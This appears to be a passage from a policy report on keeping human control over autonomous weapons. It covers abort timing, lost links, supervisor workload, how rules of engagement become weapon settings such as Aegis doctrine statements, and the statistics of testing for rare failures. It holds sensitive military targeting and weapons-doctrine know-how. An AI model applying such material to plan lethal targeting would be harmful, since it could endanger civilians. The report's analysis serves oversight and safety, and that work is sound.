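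In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions that are more exact. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons, and its actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands the system and their own responsibility for it. Under the first condition, the 2003 Tornado shootdown was a failure of control even though the crew approved the shot, because the Patriot's criteria did not respond to the fact that the aircraft was friendly.

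The United States has resisted the phrase, arguing in a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks that the main aim should be for weapons to carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. More manual control can work against that aim, since a person who steers a bomb by hand may be less accurate than a guidance system and so more likely to kill someone they meant to spare. This is a good argument against treating control as valuable in itself, but it is less helpful when the commander's intention is vague or the weapon has misidentified the target.

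Critics also object that "meaningful human control" is too vague, because governments can all endorse it while disagreeing about whether any particular weapon meets it. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to "appropriate" human judgement. Whichever phrase they use, doctrine writers have to specify who makes which decisions, and when.

Anthropic, an AI company whose software the Pentagon has used on classified networks, has taken a stricter position than the directive. It refused to let its models be used in fully autonomous weapons because it considers the models too unreliable. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any leading company's most advanced models in such weapons.

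### Who activates, monitors and aborts

The directive places duties on people who authorise a weapon's use, direct its use or operate it. One person may do all three in a small unit, but in a larger one the roles may be split among people who are miles apart. Doctrine should require that the holder of each role be named for every mission and that each shift end with a formal handover. Otherwise two supervisors may each believe that the other is watching the weapon.

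Activation deserves the most care when nobody can recall the weapon, since it may be the last human decision about its use. The activation order could record the search area, the start and end times, the permitted targets, the last check for civilians, and the name of the supervisor. If any of these changes before launch, the officer should have to approve the order again.

A person monitoring the weapon needs something to check its "hostile" label against, such as a live image, a map of friendly forces or a report from a separate sensor. Without it, automation bias makes a wrong label even harder to catch.

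An abort control is of little use unless the supervisor has enough time to use it. Suppose a munition signals its choice of target 30 seconds before impact and can break off until five seconds before impact, leaving a 25-second window. If the signals take two seconds in total, the supervisor needs five to notice the alert, and judging the target takes 20, the abort arrives two seconds too late. The supervisor has no real chance to stop a mistake, despite having an abort button. Engineers could make the munition signal earlier, or doctrine could require it to wait for approval. Testing the whole sequence with a supervisor who doesn't know when the alert will come would show whether there is enough time.

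Doctrine can reasonably let more people abort an attack than start one. A soldier who sees a school bus near the target should not have to find the officer who authorised the launch to stop the attack. Wide authority to abort works well for a munition that can circle and try again. It is riskier for missile defence, where a mistaken abort may let a warhead through. A commander might therefore limit the power to abort to people who can see the whole air picture.

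### When the link is lost

All these arrangements depend on communications. If the link to a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform failed or degraded, the 2012 directive prohibited the weapon from selecting and engaging targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The 2023 version lists degraded communications among the causes of failure but leaves out that rule.

The definitions still provide some protection. A weapon designed to pick its own targets whenever it loses contact has an autonomous mode, so the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons no longer covers it. It would need senior review unless another exemption applied. The review requirement does not specify what the weapon should do when it loses contact, and doctrine writers have at least three options for that.

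A weapon that loses contact with its supervisor could stop attacking and go home. This protects civilians and friendly forces best, but an enemy who knows the rule can defeat the weapon with a jammer. The weapon could instead keep searching until its time runs out. Jamming would then be less effective, but nobody could stop a mistake while the weapon was jammed, so this option makes sense only in areas where an unsupervised weapon would be acceptable.

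One compromise is to let the weapon finish an attack that a person has already approved, but only for a short time. Even two minutes may be too long if the target is moving, because a vehicle travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers about 1.3 kilometres in that time and could go from an empty road into a village. For a parked missile launcher, the same limit may be stricter than necessary. Doctrine could set different limits for moving and stationary targets, provided the weapon can reliably tell them apart.

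Doctrine also needs a rule for when the weapon changes modes. Losing the link for three seconds may not justify ending a mission, but if the link has been down for a minute, the supervisor may have been trying to send an abort. The weapon's software needs a fixed threshold, and the supervisor needs to know it.

### How many weapons can one person supervise?

Even with a perfect link, one person can handle only a limited number of requests. Suppose a supervisor has 20 weapons, and each needs one 20-second decision every five minutes. Those decisions would take 400 seconds, but five minutes is only 300. The supervisor can make 15 of them, so the backlog grows by five requests every five minutes. After half an hour, 30 requests are waiting, and a new one waits ten minutes for an answer.

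One person could in theory handle 15 weapons if each request arrived exactly when the last one ended, but in practice requests arrive unevenly. If they arrive at random and each takes 20 seconds to handle, the average wait is 20u / (2(1 − u)) seconds, where u is the share of the supervisor's time that requests take up.

| Weapons | Attention needed in every 300 seconds | Average wait before the supervisor starts |
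|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 seconds | 5 seconds |
| 10 | 200 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 12 | 240 seconds | 40 seconds |
| 14 | 280 seconds | 140 seconds |
| 15 | 300 seconds | Grows without limit |
| 20 | 400 seconds | Grows by about 100 seconds every five minutes |

Going from ten weapons to 14 makes the average wait seven times as long. The figures are also optimistic, because they leave out the effects of fatigue, radio calls and second looks at difficult images on the supervisor's speed. Combat may also produce many requests at once. If ten weapons find targets at the same moment, the last one waits three minutes, and a vehicle travelling at 40 kilometres an hour moves two kilometres in that time.

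Doctrine must specify what a weapon does while it waits for a person to approve an attack. If it holds fire, it may lose the target. If it fires when nobody answers, a person is no longer approving each attack, and a busy supervisor may not know which ones went ahead.

The simplest remedy is to give the supervisor fewer weapons. With ten, the supervisor is busy two-thirds of the time. Slowing the pace has the same effect. If each of the 20 weapons requests approval once every ten minutes, together they need 200 seconds of attention in every 300. The force then searches less ground or attacks fewer targets. Asking the supervisor to decide in ten seconds would also halve the workload, but if a proper check takes 20 seconds, the extra approvals would be worth very little.

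Delegating to a second supervisor keeps the decisions with people but requires another trained operator, and each supervisor must know which weapons they are responsible for. Delegating to software requires fewer people. If half of the decisions concern routes and search patterns, the software can take those over and leave the person ten decisions about targets, which take 200 seconds. If the software also takes over decisions about targets, the weapon becomes autonomous and needs senior approval before anyone uses it that way, unless an exemption applies.

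## How are rules of engagement written for a weapon that selects targets?

Rules of engagement (ROE), the orders that govern when soldiers may use force, leave much to the judgement of the person holding the weapon. When the weapon selects its own targets, staff have to turn the rules into settings before launch, and the weapon follows those settings exactly.

The general rules of engagement for American forces, the Standing ROE, are secret, so the *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a guide for military lawyers, prints only extracts. In a passage that is now public, the Joint Chiefs of Staff explain that the Secretary of Defense approves the Standing ROE and commanders at every level write further rules for their own missions. These further rules must comply with the law and with the rules set by the commanders' superiors. Drafters in other countries can start from a NATO template or from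 the *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement*, a public model by Cole, Drew and colleagues (2009), serving and retired officers from Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States.

### What a machine can measure

Under the American rules, a unit commander always has the right and the duty to defend the unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force, and hostile intent is a threat of imminent force. A senior authority can also declare an enemy force hostile. Troops may then attack its members without waiting for a threat, but they first need positive identification, meaning reasonable certainty that the target is legitimate. The rules also set the level of command that must approve an action. A platoon leader, for example, might be free to return rifle fire but need a general's consent for an air strike near a hospital.

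Vestner (2021), in *Military Operations and Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that ROE could give an AI system a permitted zone, a list of tasks, time checks, and lists of targets it may attack and targets it may not. The system would flag anything unexpected, and in some situations its operator would have to refer the decision to a higher commander. The table uses invented examples to show how staff might write the usual elements of ROE as conditions that a weapon can check.

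| Element | Condition the weapon can check | What the condition misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile act | A missile has left the object | Whether the crew fired at anyone or were testing the missile |
| Hostile intent | The object is approaching above a set speed with a targeting radar switched on | Why it is approaching |
| Positive identification | The image matches a listed type closely enough, and the object sends no friendly reply | Whether a friendly crew has captured the vehicle or has a broken transponder |
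| Approval level | The weapon has received a code that only one post holds | Whether the officer had the time and evidence to judge |
| Place and time | The target is inside a boundary, and the clock is inside a window | Who has entered the area since the last check |

Limits on place and time are the easiest rules to write for a machine, and rules about hostile intent are the hardest. An aircraft flying straight at a ship may be attacking, lost or on its normal route, and its speed and heading can be the same in each case. A declared hostile force is easier for a machine to identify if its members use distinctive equipment, since the weapon then only has to recognise a type of ship or tank. The weapon loses that advantage when the enemy fights in civilian clothes.

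Converting rules of engagement into weapon settings also changes what the rules do. Rules for people are mostly permissions, so a soldier who may fire at any car that drives through a checkpoint can still hold fire if the driver looks confused. If an engineer enters the same rule as a condition for attack, the weapon will attack every car that meets it. The people writing the settings therefore have to add the exceptions a soldier would have made, but they can add only the ones they anticipate.

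### How an Aegis crew programs its ship

The US Navy has long written such settings. On ships with the Aegis air-defence system, the crew programs "doctrine statements" that determine what the system may engage and how much human approval it needs. These are closer to ROE that a computer can carry out than to doctrine in the usual sense. Paul Scharre describes them in *Army of None* (2018), relying largely on Captain Galluch, who had commanded the Aegis destroyer *Ramage*.

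The system has four settings. In Manual, sailors direct each engagement. In Semi-Auto, the computer works out how to hit the target and a person decides whether to fire. Auto SM automates more of the work, but a person must still act before the ship launches a missile. In Auto-Special, the system fires at anything that meets the conditions unless a person stops it. Cruise missiles may arrive with less warning than aircraft, so a captain can use Auto-Special for them while using Auto SM for aircraft.

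Work on the statements begins months before a deployment. The officers and senior enlisted sailors who run Aegis form a board that studies the expected missions, the intelligence and the region, and recommends a set of statements to the captain. The captain approves them individually and in packages. "Non-saturation" packages are for times when the crew can examine each threat. "Saturation" packages are for an attack too heavy for the ten or twelve people on watch to handle, and the crew can activate a whole package with one button. The crew checks beforehand how the statements in a package overlap.

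When the ship reaches its operating area, the crew tests the statements against the real traffic there to see whether anything harmless would make the ship fire. They can do this safely because a key, the Fire Inhibit Switch, controls power to the weapons. With the key out or its light red, no missile can launch, even if the software sends a launch command.

Only the captain, or the tactical action officer on watch if the captain has delegated the authority in writing, may activate a statement. Activation takes seconds. Galluch said he was comfortable sailing for months with no statement active, as long as he had tested statements ready. To let the ship fire, the tactical action officer also has to turn the key until the light goes green.

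Scharre watched a crew go through this in a simulator. A manual shot took well under a minute, and Semi-Auto cut the time by more than half. Under Auto-Special, the missile launched within a few seconds of the officer turning the key to green, and the officer turned it back to red straight afterwards. In a final run, the crew destroyed their own missile in flight. The crew were experienced and faced one target at a time, so the demonstration shows how the safeguards work but is a weak test of them. Scharre also credited the Aegis community with almost thirty years without another accident like the *Vincennes* shootdown, but he was writing before the *Gettysburg* shot down a Navy fighter in 2024.

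Patriot crews in 2003 took no part in writing their system's rules, and they had much less experience than Galluch, who had served for eighteen years when he took command of the *Ramage*. The officer who made the decision in the first Patriot shootdown was a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh from training.

### Inside a doctrine statement

The US Navy also uses doctrine statements in the Ship Self-Defense System, which protects aircraft carriers and amphibious ships. The table gives the main entries of an example from *Integrated Ship Defense* (Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey, 2001).

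| Setting | Missile | Gun | Decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of object | Air | Air | Air |
| Identification threshold | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Invalid replies to an encrypted friend-or-foe query | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimum speed | 500 knots | 500 knots | Not set |
| Response | Normal | Sensitive | Normal |
| Automation | Automatic | Automatic | Semi-automatic |
| Missiles authorised | 2 | Not applicable | Not applicable |

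"Unknown" seems to mean that an object can qualify without anyone identifying it as hostile. Most of the protection for civilian aircraft then comes from the 500-knot threshold. An airliner climbing away from an airport flies well below that speed, but one at cruising height with a strong tailwind can exceed it over the ground. The encrypted query does little to protect airliners because they don't carry the military equipment to answer it. The same encrypted mode also performed badly over Iraq in 2003. The example leaves the limits on altitude and on how close the object's path comes to the ship blank, but operators can set both, and a careful captain probably would. Operators also assign each statement to a particular sector around the ship.

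The case for automatic fire is mostly about time. Prengaman and colleagues describe a supersonic sea-skimming missile that crosses the horizon about 10 nautical miles away. At half a nautical mile per second, it arrives in 20 seconds, and a manual decision typically takes 15.

Engineers control the risk of a false shot by deciding how often they can tolerate one. They let the system wrongly recommend an engagement once in *x* hours, where *x* is classified. In normal automatic operation, the gun may engage wrongly once in 10*x* hours and a missile once in 100*x*. If *x* were 100, those intervals would be about six weeks for the gun and 14 months for a missile. The software gives each radar track a quality score, the base-ten logarithm of the average number of hours between false tracks of that quality. If false tracks of a given quality occur once in 24 hours, the score is 1.38, and with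 each extra point they become ten times rarer. The ship may fire only when the score reaches the threshold and the track meets the statement's other conditions.

This arrangement limits how far the settings can express a captain's intentions. Officers choose between words such as "Normal" and "Sensitive", but engineers have already fixed the number behind each word. In addition, the score mainly measures whether the radar is following a real object. An airliner could therefore score very well, so other settings have to protect it.

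Aegis is the clearest precedent for writing ROE as settings, but it relies on rules that a crew can read. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an article on human control, distinguishes automated systems, which apply clear rules to unambiguous data, from autonomous ones, which have to interpret an unstructured world. A speed limit of 500 knots is a rule for an automated system, but "attack armoured vehicles" calls for an autonomous one if learned software decides what counts as an armoured vehicle, because the crew can check the wording but not how the software classifies vehicles. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper, likewise describes the urgent problem as the spread of modern AI to many more situations than earlier, more bounded systems faced.

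### Hold, tight and free

A doctrine statement can run to a dozen entries, but air defenders also use a much shorter kind of instruction, the weapons control status:

- Weapons hold: fire only in self-defence or on a specific order.
- Weapons tight: fire only at targets positively identified as hostile.
- Weapons free: fire at anything not positively identified as friendly.

US Air Force doctrine treats weapons control status, warning conditions and fire control orders as three tools for managing an air-defence battle. Commanders may give lower levels the authority to use them.

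In 2026 Will Thibeau of the Claremont Institute, a conservative think tank, proposed governing autonomous weapons in the same way. His article *Machines Under Command*, published in The American Mind and reprinted by Blaze Media (2026), argues that the armed forces already have the framework they need. The responsible commander would set a status for each autonomous weapon, and the harder it is to tell targets from everything else, the more restrictive that status would have to be. Thibeau would allow tight or free against warships in a declared conflict zone in the Taiwan Strait with little civilian traffic. In downtown Tehran he would require hold, with a person authorising every engagement.

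The proposal has several advantages. Commanders know the vocabulary, each status has an owner who must answer for it, and permission is tied to the surroundings. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, had similarly urged in its advice on UN talks about these weapons that any evaluation of them include the operating environment and the mission.

The three statuses would need changes to suit a machine. Weapons free relies on friendly aircraft being able to identify themselves. A bus cannot identify itself as friendly, so the rule, read literally, would let a weapon attack it, although the law of war would not. Weapons hold also has a gap, because it permits self-defence. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 believed they were defending themselves. A munition with nobody aboard has little need for that exception, so doctrine could remove it.

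Thibeau also leaves open who measures the difficulty of telling targets apart, and what the limits are. One usable measure is the share of the weapon's "hostile" calls that staff expect to be correct in the area of operation. This share can differ greatly between areas even with the same software, because it depends on how many of the objects there are hostile. A force could set a minimum share for "tight" and require "hold" below it. Intelligence staff would have to estimate the mix of objects, and should do so again for each operation. The Taiwan Strait is one of the world's busiest shipping routes in peacetime, and in a war it might contain friendly warships as well as enemy ones.

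### One weapon in two settings

The table gives possible rules of engagement for using a hypothetical loitering munition in two places. The munition can search for two hours with radar and a camera, and its software recognises several types of warship and mobile missile launcher. It can break off an attack until five seconds before impact.

| Rule | Declared conflict zone at sea | Crowded city |
|---|---|---|
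| Status | Tight | Hold, with no self-defence exception |
| Area | A square with sides of 30 kilometres, away from shipping lanes | A circle 200 metres across, around a launcher that an operator has found |
| Time window | One hour, after which the munition disarms itself and ditches | Five minutes, with each approval lasting 20 seconds |
| Target classes | Two listed types of enemy missile ship | Only the launcher that the operator selected |
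| Approval level | The task group commander approves the area, time and targets before launch | A named officer watching live video approves each attack |
| Abort rule | Any watch officer may abort. The munition breaks off if the target leaves the area or the match weakens | Anyone watching may abort. The munition also breaks off if the link fails or the approval expires, and flies to an empty site |

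The munition is autonomous at sea and semi-autonomous in the city, so approval to use it in the city would not cover its use at sea.

At sea, "weapons tight" is safer than "weapons free". Weapons free would allow an attack on a trawler that has turned off its identification signal, because the trawler isn't positively identified as friendly, while weapons tight would rule it out because the trawler doesn't match either type of missile ship. If a ship does match but is broadcasting a civilian signal, the munition should hold fire and refer the decision to its supervisor, since the signal may be a trick or the match may be wrong. If the link to the supervisor is down, the munition should not attack that ship.

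The square is safe only while staff know what is about to enter it. A merchant ship at 20 knots covers about 18.5 kilometres in half an hour. If staff check the traffic every 30 minutes, they also need to watch a belt of that width around the square. The square and belt together cover about 4,200 square kilometres, almost five times the area they want to search. With a check every ten minutes, the total falls to about 1,760 square kilometres. Staff also have to be able to reach the munition if they find a ferry heading for the square. If they can't, the rules should allow a launch only if nothing in the wider area could enter the square within the hour.

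In the city, a person running at 15 kilometres an hour covers about 83 metres in the 20 seconds an approval lasts, and another 21 metres in the final five seconds, when nobody can stop the attack. The officer therefore needs a view well beyond the area the warhead would damage. These rules waste most of the munition's endurance, and an enemy with a jammer could keep it from attacking at all. A commander who cannot accept these limits should use a different weapon, since relaxing the link rule would permit an attack that nobody could see or stop.

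### Context, surrender and changing orders

Ray Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, objects that no setting can capture the context ground combat requires. In August 2009 he was leading a US Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it, so he gave permission to fire. They had the wrong location, and a gunshot wounded one Ranger while a ricochet nearly blinded another.

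Ramos concludes that machines should inform such decisions, not make them. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and soldiers weigh behaviour and social cues that a sensor doesn't record as such. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work where there is little clutter, such as at high altitude or on the open ocean. His position is close to Thibeau's, although Ramos argues against these weapons and Thibeau argues for them.

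Ramos's story supports a narrower conclusion than the one he draws. Experienced people with good sensors and plenty of context still made the mistake, and he thinks software that flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. The episode does show that several reports can agree and still be wrong, so a rule requiring two or three matching sources would not have stopped the shooting.

Heller (2023) replies more generally to this kind of objection, arguing that critics compare autonomous weapons with an idealised soldier who perceives accurately and reasons calmly. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, adds in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* that software doesn't suffer from hunger, stress or lack of sleep, and that uncrewed aircraft can watch a target for longer before anyone acts. He is describing what good design could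 achieve and offers no error rates from combat. Marta Bo, answering Heller, disputes that these weapons will be far more accurate than people and rejects the comparison itself. For a doctrine writer, the useful comparison is between a particular weapon under particular rules and the people who would otherwise do the job.

A weapon that can easily identify enemy forces may still fail to recognise that they are surrendering. In 1991, Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island signalled their surrender to an American Pioneer drone, and the people watching its video understood. Engineers could program a weapon to spare anyone under a white flag, but surrendering troops may raise their hands, leave their vehicles or stop firing. A rule narrow enough to exclude these signs would miss many of them, while a broad rule would let an enemy protect a tank by faking surrender. The munition in the naval example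 has the same problem, because a warship whose crew has surrendered still matches the list. The safest rule is to confine unsupervised attacks to places and phases of a battle where surrender is very unlikely, and to bring in a person once the enemy begins to give way.

A third objection is that the rules may change while the weapon is in the air. Deveraux (2026), in a US Army War College monograph, urges the Pentagon to define human judgement across the whole engagement process rather than fixate on what an operator can do after activation. That is sensible, since most settings date from before launch, but those earlier judgements can go out of date. Suppose a ceasefire begins at 10.00 and a munition launched at 9.30 is authorised to search until 10.30. If jamming blocks the new order, the munition will keep searching for half an hour under rules that its own side has cancelled. Doctrine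 can require that no weapon without a reliable link stay armed for longer than the notice commanders would have of a change.

Vestner mentions suggestions that an AI system could choose which ROE to apply based on its surroundings or mission. This would be dangerous if the software could loosen its own rules after mistaking a town for open country. Doctrine could let a weapon switch itself from "weapons tight" to the more restrictive "weapons hold", but never from hold to tight.

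### Can a machine follow a commander's intent?

Mission command is an established way for soldiers to handle orders that no longer fit the situation. The commander states an operation's purpose and limits, and subordinates decide how to achieve the purpose. *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Michael, 2020) recommends this as a framework for autonomous weapons. Michael, a US Air Force major who wrote the paper as a student at an Army college, argues that mission command has proved effective in combat, copes with ambiguity and keeps the commander as the final decision-maker.

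US Army doctrine lists seven principles of mission command, some of which apply to a machine better than others. Testers can measure a weapon's competence. A commander can accept risk on its behalf and write a mission order for the people who launch it. The crew can trust the weapon, though the trust is not mutual. But shared understanding, commander's intent and disciplined initiative depend on a subordinate who knows why the commander gave the order.

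Suppose a commander wants to stop an enemy brigade from crossing a river before dawn and orders attacks on military trucks at the bridge. At 4 a.m. the brigade turns back, and refugees start crossing in abandoned army trucks. A lieutenant would see that the reason for the order no longer applied and would hold fire. A munition set to attack military trucks on the bridge would still attack, because the refugees' trucks would match its settings for target type, place and time, even though the attack would no longer serve the commander's purpose.

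Deptula describes an opposite case, in which understanding the purpose made an attack possible. When he commanded the force policing the no-fly zone over northern Iraq, the Iraqi military placed anti-aircraft weapons next to legally protected sites. He had his aircraft drop bombs with no explosive in them, which destroyed the weapons without the blast that would have made the attacks unlawful. He tells the story to show the value of accuracy, but he also found an option that a list of settings might well have left out, and a weapon with only the rule "no attacks near protected sites" would not have attacked at all.

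Vestner expects AI systems to be most valuable when they have the wide discretion that mission command gives to people. He also thinks that programming and operators' inputs will replace formal orders to machines, and that inputs during an operation may be very precise. The second point is the safer guide for an untried weapon. The people around the weapon can still work under mission command. The commander explains the purpose to the supervisor, who turns it into settings and has the authority to recall the weapon when the settings no longer serve the purpose. The order that accompanies the settings therefore has to state the purpose, including what would make the attack unnecessary.

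## What can testing establish before first combat use?

A rule that limits a munition to two types of missile ship protects other ships only if the software can distinguish them from those two types. Before the weapon's first battle, almost all the evidence about this comes from tests. Tests are good at exposing common faults in the conditions testers try, but they reveal much less about rare mistakes, and an enemy can change the conditions afterwards.

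### Verification, validation and the kinds of testing

Verification checks whether engineers built what the specification describes, and validation checks whether the result does what its users need. Suppose a specification requires a loitering munition to recognise one model of tank from two kilometres away in clear weather. A munition that does this passes verification, but it could still fail validation if the enemy keeps its tanks under camouflage nets, which the specification didn't mention.

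Developmental testing takes place while engineers can still change the design fairly cheaply. The manufacturer and the programme's own engineers run most of it, often varying one condition at a time so they can trace a fault to its cause. In operational testing, ordinary troops use the weapon on realistic missions, preferably against people playing the enemy, and a test agency outside the programme judges the results. Many American weapons also go through live-fire testing, which examines how well a system survives attack and how much damage its munitions do.

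Good results in developmental testing don't guarantee good results in operations, because technical measures of an AI system's performance may not correlate directly with its operational performance (CNAS, 2025). For example, a classifier might improve from 95 to 97 per cent accuracy while the crew using it gets slower because the new version sends them more borderline cases.

Learned software also makes it harder to say what testers have tested. Training the same software twice on the same data can produce two different models, so a test result applies to the trained model tested, not to the design in general. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* acknowledges that comprehensive testing "has become challenging for many AI components".

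### What the Pentagon demands before fielding

Directive 3000.09 requires realistic developmental and operational testing of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, however it is purchased. Together with training and doctrine, the tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts. Scharre (2023) points out that the older text used the stricter word "ensure". The new wording is more realistic, since no test can ensure how a weapon will behave in war, but it leaves officials to decide how much confidence is sufficient.

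In the directive, the U.S. Department of Defense aims to reduce the risk of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job, but it sets no figure for those levels. The directive also requires the standard of testing to reflect the harm a mistake could cause. A sentry gun that fires at people should therefore need stronger evidence than a jammer.

The directive's definition of failure includes human error, confusing controls, jamming, spoofing and decoys as well as faulty code. A test that measures only how well the software labels pictures therefore leaves out much of what can go wrong.

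For weapons that need senior review, officials examine the test plans before formal development and the results before fielding. By then, testers must have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour that appears later. A waiver for urgent military need can remove this review, but the duty to test, which is in a different section, still applies.

In December 2024, the Department of Defense issued more detailed rules for operational testing in *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Two months later, it published the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025).

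The manual divides data into four sets. Developers train a model on the first set and tune it with the second. They share the third with testers, so that both groups measure the finished model in the same way. Testers keep the fourth set from developers, who could otherwise adjust the model until it gets the test pictures right without making it any better at recognising tanks in the field. None of the examples in the fourth set may appear in the other three, and some must be unlike the training data, to show how the model performs in unfamiliar conditions.

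Testers must examine the users as well as the model. They assess how well users can predict what the system will do, including outside the conditions it was designed for, and whether users notice unexpected behaviour in time to prevent harm. The manual also lists accuracy, precision and recall as measures. Precision, the share of "hostile" calls that are correct, is of little use to a commander who doesn't know the mix of objects in the test.

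The manual does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, or to generative AI. The Pentagon intends to add them when methods for testing them mature. Reinforcement learning trained at least some of the agents in DARPA's simulated dogfights, so the Pentagon has already tried it for air combat. A weapon that uses reinforcement learning still has to meet the directive's general requirements, but testers have less guidance on how to check that it does.

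### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a weapon picks the wrong target with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a mistake is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance is only 5 per cent. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in a 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

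| Trials with no failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Sixty successes in a row can't rule out a failure rate of about 1 in 20. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure, which takes 300 days at ten trials a day. If the weapon fails once, they need about 4,740 trials in total to support the same claim.

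Even a rate of 1 in 1,000 may not be low enough for a munition that passes hundreds of civilian vehicles in one search.

Testers can collect results faster by counting every object the software classifies. If a munition flies over 200 civilian vehicles on each flight, 15 flights produce 3,000 classifications. But the 200 results from one flight share the same light, weather and sensor, and perhaps the same few models of car. If the software classifies one of those vehicles correctly, it will probably classify the next one correctly too, so the second result adds little information.

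Survey statisticians commonly adjust for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of trials in each batch and *r* measures how alike the results within a batch are, from 0 to 1. With 200 classifications per flight and *r* at 0.1, the divisor is 20.9. The 3,000 classifications count as about 144 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.1 per cent to about 2 per cent. If *r* is 1, they count as only 15 independent trials, and the bound is about 18 per cent.

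Testers can't estimate *r* from a perfect record, because without any failures they can't see whether failures cluster. They have to judge it from how much conditions varied between flights. They should discount 15 flights over the same road on sunny mornings much more than 15 flights over different terrain in different seasons.

No discount applied to test results can make up for leaving a condition untested. Suppose the force will use the munition in fog 5 per cent of the time, and the software misclassifies half of all vehicles in fog. The munition's overall failure rate is then at least 2.5 per cent, even though it could succeed in every one of thousands of trials in clear air.

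Testing every combination of conditions is rarely possible. Five conditions with four settings each, such as four kinds of weather and four kinds of terrain, make 1,024 combinations, and testing each one 3,000 times would take about 3 million trials. Combinatorial testing, which the 2024 manual mentions, can find faults with fewer trials. A well-designed set of 16 can cover every pair of settings, so that each kind of weather occurs at least once with each kind of terrain. These trials may show that the software fails in foggy forests, but one trial of each pair is too few to give a useful estimate of how often it fails there.

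### Adding an older weapon's test record

If 3,000 trials are too expensive, testers can run fewer and combine the results with a predecessor's record. A power prior, which Ibrahim and Chen described in *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models* (2000), gives the older data a weight between 0 and 1. At 0, the analyst ignores the old record, and at 1, each old trial counts as much as a new one. If the data are counts of successes and failures, the analyst multiplies both of the old counts by the weight.

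Suppose an older weapon failed twice in 400 trials and its successor has not failed in 60. The analyst starts from a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. This prior has the same effect on the estimate as adding one imaginary failure and one imaginary success. If the analyst gives the older weapon's results weight *a*, the successor's estimated mean failure rate is (1 + 2*a*) / (62 + 400*a*).

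| Weight on the older record | What the older record adds | Estimated mean failure rate | 95% chance that the rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| 0.25 | Half a failure in 100 trials | 0.9% | 2.4% |
| 1 | 2 failures in 400 trials | 0.65% | 1.4% |

Giving the older record full weight cuts the estimate by more than half. The reduction comes only from changing an assumption about how similar the two weapons are, not from further trials of the new one.

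The 60 new trials can't show whether that assumption is right. If the new weapon has the same failure rate as the old one, 0.5 per cent, the chance of 60 clean trials is about 74 per cent. If it is four times as likely to fail, the chance is still about 30 per cent, so a clean record would not be surprising in either case. The trials would reveal only a much larger difference, such as a failure rate of 10 per cent.

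Engineers have to justify the weight they give a predecessor's record by comparing the two weapons function by function. If a new munition keeps its predecessor's engine and wings, the record of engine failures might get a high weight. If it has new recognition software, the record of recognition errors should get little or no weight. Analysts should also publish the resulting estimate at several weights. If the munition is acceptable only at a weight of 0.8 or more, the decision to field it rests mainly on the engineers' view of how similar it is to its predecessor.

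The Stryker, an eight-wheeled US Army vehicle, shows how this kind of borrowing can work when there is more data. Its variants, which include troop carriers, ambulances and mortar carriers, have much in common mechanically. In *Statistical Methods for Combining Information* (2015), Dickinson, Freeman and colleagues combined breakdown records from the Strykers' developmental and operational tests, and estimated reliability more precisely than analysts had from the operational test alone. In 2004, a National Research Council panel had examined ways of combining information on the same vehicles.

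Strykers break down often enough for statisticians to estimate from the data how variants and test phases differ, instead of relying entirely on a discount that somebody chose. They can't do this for a weapon with no recorded failures. Breakdowns also have similar causes in similar vehicles, whereas two recognition programs can make different mistakes in the same scene. The Stryker study is therefore good evidence for pooling data on mechanical reliability but much weaker evidence for pooling data on target recognition.

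### Simulation

Simulation allows many more trials than live testing because it doesn't use up munitions. A million simulated attacks with no mistakes would put the upper bound on the error rate at about 3 in a million, but that bound applies to the real weapon only as far as the simulation is accurate.

Testers can measure the simulator's accuracy by recording its predictions before a set of live trials and comparing them with the results. Even if it predicts success or failure correctly in all 60 trials, by the rule of three it could still be wrong in nearly 5 per cent of cases, so a comparison this small can't support a claimed error rate of 1 in 1,000. Testers learn more from each flight if they compare measurements, such as the predicted and actual sensor images, because these can reveal small errors that a pass-or-fail score would hide.

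If the same graphics program produced both the synthetic training pictures and the test pictures, the software may also have learned to recognise a quirk in the graphics, such as an unnaturally sharp edge around vehicles. It would then score well in simulation but perform badly in the field. The manual allows synthetic data even in the testers' secret set, but their test plans must clearly identify which data are real.

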